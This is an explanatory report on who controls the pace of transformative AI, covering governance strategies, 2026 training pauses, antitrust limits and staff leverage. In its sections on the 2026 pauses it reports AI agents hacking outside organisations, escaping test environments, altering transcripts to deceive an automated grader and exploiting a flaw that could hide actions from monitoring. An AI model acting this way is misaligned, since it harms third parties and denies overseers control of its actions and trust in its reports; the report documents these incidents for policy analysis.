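# Who decides how transformative AI is developed: the roles of developers, governments, international bodies and the public

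## What are the three strategies, and whose cooperation does each need?

AI governance is the study and practice of steering how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the field focuses on what researchers call transformative AI, which nobody has built yet and which would change society and the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The companies closest to building it are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. There are three broad proposals for managing its arrival. Developers and states could continue building under shared safety rules. One state or a small alliance could try to build it first and stay ahead. Or states could jointly stop or sharply slow development until someone knows how to build the technology safely. The people who favour a strategy are often not the people who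 could carry it out.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult partly because alignment is hard to measure, since a system could behave well in tests only because doing so serves some other goal. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, so governments can find, count and withhold compute more easily than ideas or code. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with less and less human work. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was starting to happen across the industry. If he is right, people have less time to steer the technology.

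### The strategies and their proponents

In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Martin, Bullock and Katzke compared the three proposals. After reviewing the literature and talking with experts, they named the proposals cooperative development, strategic advantage and global moratorium.

In cooperative development, several developers and states keep building AI, but none seeks dominance and they put defensive uses first. Martin and colleagues assume that dangerous capabilities will probably spread eventually, so the strategy aims to lengthen careful developers' lead over careless ones. The careful developers would use that time to build defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks, tools that check whether other AI systems are aligned, and forecasting systems that help officials decide. Proponents differ over how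 much the state should do. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants mostly private work on defensive technology. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pictures a responsible developer building defences for the government and filling the economic niches that dangerous AI could otherwise occupy. The researcher Carl Shulman stresses AI-assisted checks and balances inside government. Martin and colleagues also list the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Anthropic as proponents. Anthropic's published checklist ends with the company handing powerful systems to a more accountable decision-maker. Some versions go as far as "soft nationalisation", in which a few favoured companies work closely with the state.

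Strategic advantage rests on the belief that cooperation will fail, either because AI helps attackers more than defenders or because rival states will compete regardless of what anyone proposes. So one state or a small coalition, in practice the United States and its allies, nationalises or nearly nationalises its AI companies. It builds enormous data centres, recruits the best researchers, and uses export controls and perhaps cyber operations to hold back its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that on short timelines the pressure to race is too strong to escape. The economist Samuel Hammond expects centralised control to come anyway, and sees destructive misuse as the alternative. Martin and colleagues see a precursor of the strategy in the work of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. They acknowledge that the strategy means an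 arms race that is hard to call off and a single project with no backup if it goes wrong.

Under a global moratorium, states jointly halt or sharply slow development beyond an agreed level of capability. They cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, control sales of high-end chips, or both. They also need verification, or ways to check that the others are complying, because a party could break the agreement, openly or in a covert military project, and gain on those who keep it. Supporters include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and the campaign group PauseAI. None of the detailed plans is a permanent ban. The report *A Narrow Path* proposes a twenty-year pause, after which development would resume. The Existential Risk Observatory, another campaign group, proposes a treaty that would take effect only once models cross specific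 danger thresholds.

### Which strategy, under which conditions

Which of the three strategies the authors prefer depends mainly on two unknowns. One is the timeline, the number of years until AI can fully substitute for a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. This milestone is easier to test for than a second industrial revolution. A short timeline is under 5 years, a medium one is 5 to 20, and a long one is over 20.

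The other unknown is how hard alignment will be, rated on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current methods are enough, mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people rate highly. Levels 4 to 7 require methods that are still experimental, such as probes that read a model's internal workings. At level 8 and above, either alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or no method works. The boundaries are loose, and in places the paper counts level 4 as easy.

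| Alignment difficulty | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage; moratorium if extremely short | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperation with stronger oversight; strategic advantage has a case at levels 5–6 | Cooperation |
| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, most clearly under 10 years | Cooperation |

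Martin and colleagues treat cooperation as the default because it carries the fewest risks of its own. It doesn't concentrate power or give up the technology's benefits. It does need time for regulators to learn and for defences to spread. With more than twenty years available, they prefer it even where alignment is very hard, since a safer kind of AI may emerge in the meantime.

Short timelines change the answer because one capable actor can attack as soon as the technology works, whereas a defence such as better cybersecurity protects a society only after most of that society has adopted it by lawful and consensual means. A single accountable power that keeps the technology to itself could limit misuse. But starting such a project too early does harm, because rivals speed up and the leader gains nothing lasting.

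If alignment is nearly impossible, it doesn't matter who wins the race. The paper calls this a "suicide race", in which only a halt makes sense. It also prefers a moratorium if timelines are extremely short, even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. When the paper was written, "extremely short" meant 2027.

All of this depends on the authors' assumptions that all three strategies are feasible in principle, that the reader starts out indifferent between them (which they call unrealistic), that China might engage in good faith, and that companies may make honest efforts to follow rules on testing.

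### How feasible, and how certain?

The authors rank the strategies by what they call feasibility to enact, with cooperation first, strategic advantage second and a moratorium third. By this they mean only how likely the AI governance community is to convince "the relevant actors" to adopt matching policies, not whether those policies would work.

The paper's evidence is the state of policy in late 2024. Governments had already set up reporting requirements, AI safety institutes and international summits, all of which fit a strategy of cooperation. The United States was investing in domestic chip production and defence AI, and congressional committees had suggested building the capacity to develop human-level AI, but nobody had nationalised a laboratory. Proposals for a moratorium had drawn attention but had not led to legislation. The paper cites precedents for restraint, which was partly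 successful for nuclear and chemical weapons, more successful for biological weapons, and most successful for human cloning and space-based weapons. It adds that AI differs from all of these in important ways.

So the ranking measures how far each strategy was from Western policy at one moment, not how many parties could block it. One determined administration could go much of the way toward strategic advantage by itself, while cooperation may be the smallest step from existing practice and still require many companies and several governments to agree. For example, California's bill SB 1047, classified in the paper as a cooperative measure, failed despite strong support. Advocates of a moratorium also dispute its last place in the ranking. They argue that controlling chips extends existing export controls, whereas cooperation has to hold standards steady among competitors and strategic advantage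 has to avoid both war and authoritarian capture. That is a reasonable point about implementation, but it doesn't establish which governments would have to consent.

Leaving a strategy can be harder than entering it. Martin and colleagues think states could move from cooperation to either alternative, most simply to a moratorium, by tightening the limits on frontier models. An arms race destroys the trust needed to return to cooperation. A moratorium could give way to cooperation, and *A Narrow Path* plans for that. But if chips keep improving while research is paused, lifting the ban could cause a sudden jump in capability. Martin and colleagues see no workable way to move from a moratorium to strategic advantage.

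Nobody knows which cell of the table describes the world, and this was the main objection from a reader who commented on the paper's online posting. The reader argued that cooperation is the right choice only if alignment is extremely likely to be easy, because misalignment could be so much worse than delay that even a modest chance of hard alignment favours a moratorium. In an invented example where misalignment is a hundred times as bad as a long delay, a successful moratorium becomes the better choice once the chance of hard alignment passes one in a hundred. The reader made one exception, for a moratorium with a reasonable chance of preventing safe AI for ever.

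One of the authors conceded in reply that each preference in the paper assumes the timeline and the difficulty are known, and that a model with full probabilities would probably strengthen the case for a moratorium. But the author disagreed that delay is a moratorium's only downside. Advocates can push for a moratorium but can't guarantee one, and if the push fails, careful developers may have lost their lead to someone who builds a misaligned system. The author judged a half-successful moratorium the worst outcome of all where alignment is achievable.

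The reader also objected that supporters of strategic advantage must be confident that their side will win the race and that its victory would be better than the other side's. The author did prefer American control to Chinese control, but based the case for strategic advantage on the argument that concentrated control under any actor may be safer than letting malicious actors get the technology.

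The concession removes much of the support for cooperation as a default. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone could make a moratorium hold, which no estimate of alignment difficulty will settle.

### MIRI's four scenarios, and pacing

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) divides the options differently, into four scenarios. Barnett and Scher work in MIRI's technical governance team and write on its behalf, not for the whole institute. In their favoured scenario, Off Switch and Halt, states first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, and later use them. In a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human experts in every field) and to control everyone else's AI development. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, with private companies in charge and governments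 mostly not intervening. In Threat of Sabotage, rival powers keep each other's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage any project that approaches it.

The authors rate each scenario's risk of loss of control, misuse, war and lasting bad government. They rate the halt low on every risk except lasting bad government, which they rate as moderate. The national project is high on everything except misuse. Light-Touch is high on loss of control and misuse, and sabotage is high on war. These ratings are judgements that don't rest on a model or data, and they follow in large part from the authors' belief that near-term superintelligence would escape human control by default. A reader who thinks alignment is easy would rate the scenarios differently.

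Two of the scenarios closely match strategic advantage and a moratorium. None matches well-regulated cooperation, though Light-Touch comes nearest. Barnett and Scher consider Light-Touch untenable because they expect governments to step in once AI matters militarily. They also doubt that defensive technology can keep up, since biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

Threat of Sabotage adds a possibility that the three strategies leave out, which is that a state able to wreck a rival's data centres can hold up that rival's programme without signing an agreement. The state would have to detect dangerous projects and be able to disrupt them before the rival could gain a decisive lead. The projects' security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but not foreign governments. Barnett and Scher are unsure that such a balance would last. They also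 usefully distinguish the off switch from the halt, because a government that opposes stopping now might still fund the ability to stop.

Pacing, the proposal that became prominent in 2026, means deliberately slowing frontier development without halting it. It doesn't fit a single category. Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier developers admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with employee-level access, to check whether a company does what it claims. Second, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

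Most of that is cooperative development. Like a moratorium, it aims to buy time for alignment research, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He did ask for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would work rather like a moratorium on one activity. His plan also relies heavily on strategic advantage. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported his argument that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that restrictions on chip sales to China should therefore stay. So pacing is best read as cooperation among democracies with a hedge against China, and Beijing may not cooperate with a plan designed to keep it behind. Earlier writers had already connected Anthropic with both strategies. Martin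 and colleagues cited the company's checklist as an example of cooperative development, while Barnett and Scher based their account of a national project partly on Amodei's earlier writing.

### Interests and leverage

An actor's interests (the outcomes it would prefer) often don't match its leverage (its ability to change what others do). Martin and colleagues reason that if AI carries an existential risk of even a few per cent, nearly every government that cares about its citizens has a rational motive to sign a binding treaty to halt dangerous development. That may be right, but most governments host no frontier developer and make no advanced chips, so their signatures alone would stop very little.

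Leverage comes in several kinds. Legislatures, regulators and courts can use law to compel or forbid, though mainly inside their own borders. Investors, customers and treasuries have money. The firms that make advanced chips, and the governments that license their export, can decide who can train a large model. Researchers can refuse to work or take their skills elsewhere. Employees, evaluators and intelligence services hold information that others need before they can act. Citizens have votes where elections are free. States can use force, including sabotage, cyberattack and war. Some of these are much better for stopping things than for building them. A missile can destroy a data centre and a labour strike can delay a training run, but neither is enough to make a model safe or produce a treaty.

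This section also distinguishes three powers an actor may have over a strategy. The actor may be needed for the strategy to begin, may be able to block it by preventing its adoption or making it ineffective, or may be able to end it after others have put it in place. The table below is an inference from how the strategies are supposed to work, and does not appear in Martin and colleagues or in Barnett and Scher. The sections that follow test it against events.

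| Strategy | Who must act | Who can block it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | The leading developers; the governments that can bind them; for the international part, at least the United States and China | A leading developer that refuses shared rules where no law compels it; a government that declines to legislate; a major state that chooses to race | Any leading developer or state that defects and pulls ahead; a government that takes over its developers and turns cooperation into a national bid |
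| Strategic advantage | One government with money and legal authority; the developers and researchers who have the know-how; chip suppliers; usually some allies | That government, by declining; a legislature that withholds funds or powers; researchers or suppliers who refuse in large numbers; a rival state, through theft or sabotage | The leading government, though it cannot make its rivals stop; a rival that catches up, sabotages the project or goes to war |
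| Global moratorium | The United States and China together; the states that host advanced chip production and large data centres | Either the United States or China alone; a chip-producing state that refuses controls or inspection; a legislature whose consent a treaty needs | The parties jointly, once they judge it safe; any state able to train frontier models that withdraws or cheats |

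## Can AI developers slow down without government?

A frontier developer can slow down whenever its managers choose to, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. But their training pauses lasted only weeks, outsiders could check very little of what had stopped, and no rival agreed to pause with them.

### What developers want, and what they hold

AI developers have financial and competitive reasons not to slow down. Before its flotation in November, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post that cites the filing's risk factors. Even a manager who sincerely believes in Anthropic's stated mission has a reason not to fall behind. Amodei describes the company's plan as a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that good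 practices are possible and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He thinks this works best for the company in front, but admits that being in front also speeds up the field.

Liability and market pressure may make some caution worthwhile for AI developers financially. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argued in a September post that Anthropic and OpenAI face massive product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. He also argued that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted the post.

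Developers also fear that someone less careful will take the lead. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) treats this as a collective action problem. Each developer may believe it is more careful than the others and so decide to keep going, even if all would be better off stopping together. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on existential risk, published a letter asking every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

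Developers' leverage comes from holding the models, employing most of the people who know how to build them, and knowing what the models do before anyone else does. Several of the year's incidents listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* became public only because a company went through its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Even Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that he doesn't see what the companies see in the lab.

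### What stopped in 2026, and for how long

Anthropic changed its promises about pausing twice in the first half of 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In June it called for a shared mechanism for slowing or pausing, which The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* described as a request to agree on a brake before the industry needs one. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would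 never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

The Hugging Face breach happened in July, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, an internal benchmark of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities. The model ran as many agents, or copies working on their own with software tools. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative, reports that the agents communicated through a software repository that their test environments shared, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also altered the transcripts of their work to trick the automated grader. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The magazine wrote that the agents were looking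 for answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

The breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei argued that it still mattered because, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same misalignment might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. METR's investigation doesn't establish his forecast. The breach led both companies to their first pauses.

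OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing for deployment. It put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026). AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after the hold ended. METR had examined the breach, but the dates and extent of the pause come from OpenAI.

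Anthropic then paused some of its own work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents disclosed in late July. Anthropic's own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), described a narrower step: a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause in the riskier reinforcement learning environments. Here too, the information about what stopped comes from the company itself. Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

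OpenAI's second pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public learned of the restart 22 days later, when OpenAI announced it on 23 October.

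During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. By OpenAI's account, then, the pause led to real repairs, but there is less evidence from outside the company. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes.

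During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and KTVU reports that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Withholding a product is the easiest kind of restraint to check, since anyone can see whether it is on sale. But it is limited, because the developer can still use the model and train its successors. The performance graph that OpenAI published on 22 November included GPT-6.2 and an internal model beyond it.

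Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. The company also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. It adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable, with an exemption for alignment, security and other safety work.

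Tech Trenches asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough to resume. The company also decides which research counts as capability research and which is exempt as safety research. But Tech Trenches concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. Since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, even this critic believes there was some delay. It also notes that Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

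### How much of a lead does six weeks cost?

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If "a few months" means three (13 weeks), the delay is 46 per cent of the lead over an American rival. It is 23 per cent of a 6-month lead over Chinese models and 11.5 per cent of a 12-month lead.

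In these figures, each week of delay shortens a company's lead by a full week. That is probably too pessimistic, because other research continues while pretraining is delayed, but the figures are still useful for comparing the two races. A second six-week delay would leave Anthropic one week ahead of its hypothetical American rival and still at least three months ahead of China. If the American companies all delayed together, they would lose ground only to China, and that loss would be smaller relative to their lead. So by Amodei's figures, a single company is deterred from slowing down mostly by its American rivals, and an agreement among American developers would remove most of the disadvantage.

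The same arithmetic helps to explain why the wait under his voluntary rule is so much shorter than the one he wants Congress to impose. Fourteen days is about 15 per cent of a three-month lead. If one company alone waited the 60 to 90 days that he proposes for every frontier developer, and the wait held up all its progress, it would lose 66 to 99 per cent of that lead.

Progress has also been speeding up. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that works at double speed but stops for 6 weeks of the year still makes about 1.8 times the previous year's progress. A six-week pause may therefore be a real sacrifice for a company in a race but do little to help people keep up with the technology.

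OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models while its training was paused. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 10 August, as the Hindustan Times reported, and 9to5Mac reported Grok 4.6 from Elon Musk's xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) two days later. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, though with restricted access at first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary whose claims need checking, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The last of them, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Google. However, ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had cited a delay to a Muse model over safety and security, while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

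Anthropic's earlier experience suggests that holding back can weaken a company's competitive position. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. OpenAI likewise says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", though it hasn't said how large.

### Evaluators and shared limits

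Amodei tried to overcome this problem in his September essay. In hindsight, he rejected the 2023 call for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about deception or loss of control. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two before the most dangerous capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk.

The embedded evaluators come first in Amodei's plan because a promise to go slower is worth little if nobody can confirm it. They would also report incidents and assess the alignment of training pipelines as well as finished models, so they could see a problem while a model was still in training. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. His plan is the best-known one for developers to slow themselves down, but it doesn't claim that they can do it alone. He expects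 parts of the next step, shared standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, to be "legally challenging", and he described regulation of all American frontier developers as the most effective method because it would also cover unwilling companies.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI soon matched it. This is the kind of "race to the top" that Amodei describes. The companies have been less consistent in carrying out their commitments. The blogger thezvi, who praised both commitments, concluded that the companies let evaluators in but don't give them the full access an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property.

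Critics also question the evaluators' independence. Sacks called METR intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative traces part of METR's funding to Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The magazine also says Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These are fair reasons to want someone else to choose and pay the evaluators, but they don't show that METR has been lenient with anyone. METR has published an awkward finding about Anthropic's accelerating pace, as well as the flaws it found in OpenAI's systems.

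On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed two principles as a different basis for coordination. The first is that developers should accept limits, adjustable over time, on how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is too far beyond their understanding. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI said it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

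Such thresholds need a yardstick, and OpenAI prefers perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case eight days earlier. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average, over a test text of N tokens, of how surprised the model is by what actually comes next:

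log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is the exponential of that number. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematics problems. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at log-perplexities between 0.68 and 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki proposes that developers commit to a common limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

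Perplexity is attractive because it measures something close to general ability, however the developer achieved it. A limit on compute misses gains in efficiency, which are a large part of recent progress. But Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. The measure doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and near that floor a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability. Perplexity also misses advances made after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering.

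Missing those advances is a serious fault in a safety limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same on OpenAI's own graph, although they are nearly three years apart and most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2. OpenAI's answer is to add other evaluations, which would then have to catch much of the progress that the score misses.

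Outsiders also can't confirm the scores, which come from OpenAI's internal code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted, citing TechCrunch. Pachocki's post doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report summarised in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The Vanguard USA found no other developer agreeing to the idea. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit (2026), Altman called the 30 November proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Publishing the scores was still a concession, since it told competitors where OpenAI stands.

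### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are the classic example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

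The companies' legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause. Felstead analyzes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, the others stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself, even under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal concern. A formal contract to pause together risks being held illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The commitments, notification, verification and penalties that would make companies keep to a pause are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

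Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more receptive to an argument about catastrophic AI risk. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal enforcers choose not to. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that the risk of scrutiny may deter even cooperation that is demonstrably beneficial.

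A lawsuit soon made this worry concrete. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay, that plaintiffs accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The accusation isn't evidence of an agreement, but defending against it costs money even if it has no merit.

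Government could reduce the antitrust risk through guidance or legislation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance putting good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, as an earlier article in Lawfare proposed. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Congress could also require every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead thinks such a law would be the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. He doesn't want a general exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for one a ruse.

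Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so if their unreleased models frighten them, they should slow down without asking for permission or an antitrust waiver. He is plainly right about a company acting alone, since no law stopped any of the pauses in 2026 and no official approved them.

His argument fails where he tells the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence. That would be an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and his description of them as a duopoly would help anyone suing over it. It is also doubtful that they are a duopoly. If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, Google could take the lead while the two companies stopped for half a year.

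Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the European Union has already chosen strict product liability, under rules that apply from 9 December. Liability gives each developer a reason to be careful with its own models, but it mainly takes effect after harm has happened, and it doesn't help a careful developer that expects a careless one to overtake it.

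### What Asilomar had that AI developers lack

Scientists have paused dangerous work before without a law requiring it. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from cancer-causing viruses, until someone had assessed the hazards. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for experiments they judged riskier, but ruled out the most dangerous ones.

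The scientists who called for restraint at Asilomar were leading practitioners of the technique asking one another to wait, whereas most of the tens of thousands who signed the 2023 letter on AI had no training run to stop. The biologists also asked for only a short pause on specific experiments, which left most of their research untouched. A scientist who waited risked losing credit for a discovery, a serious loss in science, but had no shareholders and no product to sell. AI developers have both, and they stay competitive by doing the work that worries them most.

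Self-restraint didn't have to last long either. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in American universities, turned the scientists' voluntary limits into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. Private companies fell outside those rules, though many said they would comply, including Genentech. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, had co-founded Genentech that April to make money from the technique. Frontier AI developers raise their money from investors and customers, so no grant-making agency can set the terms on which they train their models.

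## What power do employees, investors and chip suppliers have over developers?

AI developers can't train a model without skilled staff, money and chips. The people and companies that provide these could make a developer slow down by withholding them, but so far most have had good reasons not to.

### Employees

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and a company that lost most of its own couldn't replace them in a few weeks. American developers are so closely matched that a walkout could make a company fall behind. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's share prospectus, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, or one for every $6.6 million of the past year's revenue.

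In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power employees can have over a developer. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had offered them jobs. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

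The threat was credible because nearly all the employees joined it and they all had jobs available elsewhere. They also had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors never said they had acted over safety, so it isn't clear that the staff overruled a decision made out of caution. But the episode showed that a board with full legal control can lose to a workforce whose interests match the chief executive's.

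In the largest staff action of 2026, employees asked much less of their employers. In "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement published on 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Shivam stressed in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the signatories aren't calling for a pause or for slowing today's models. They want the option to slow down later, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

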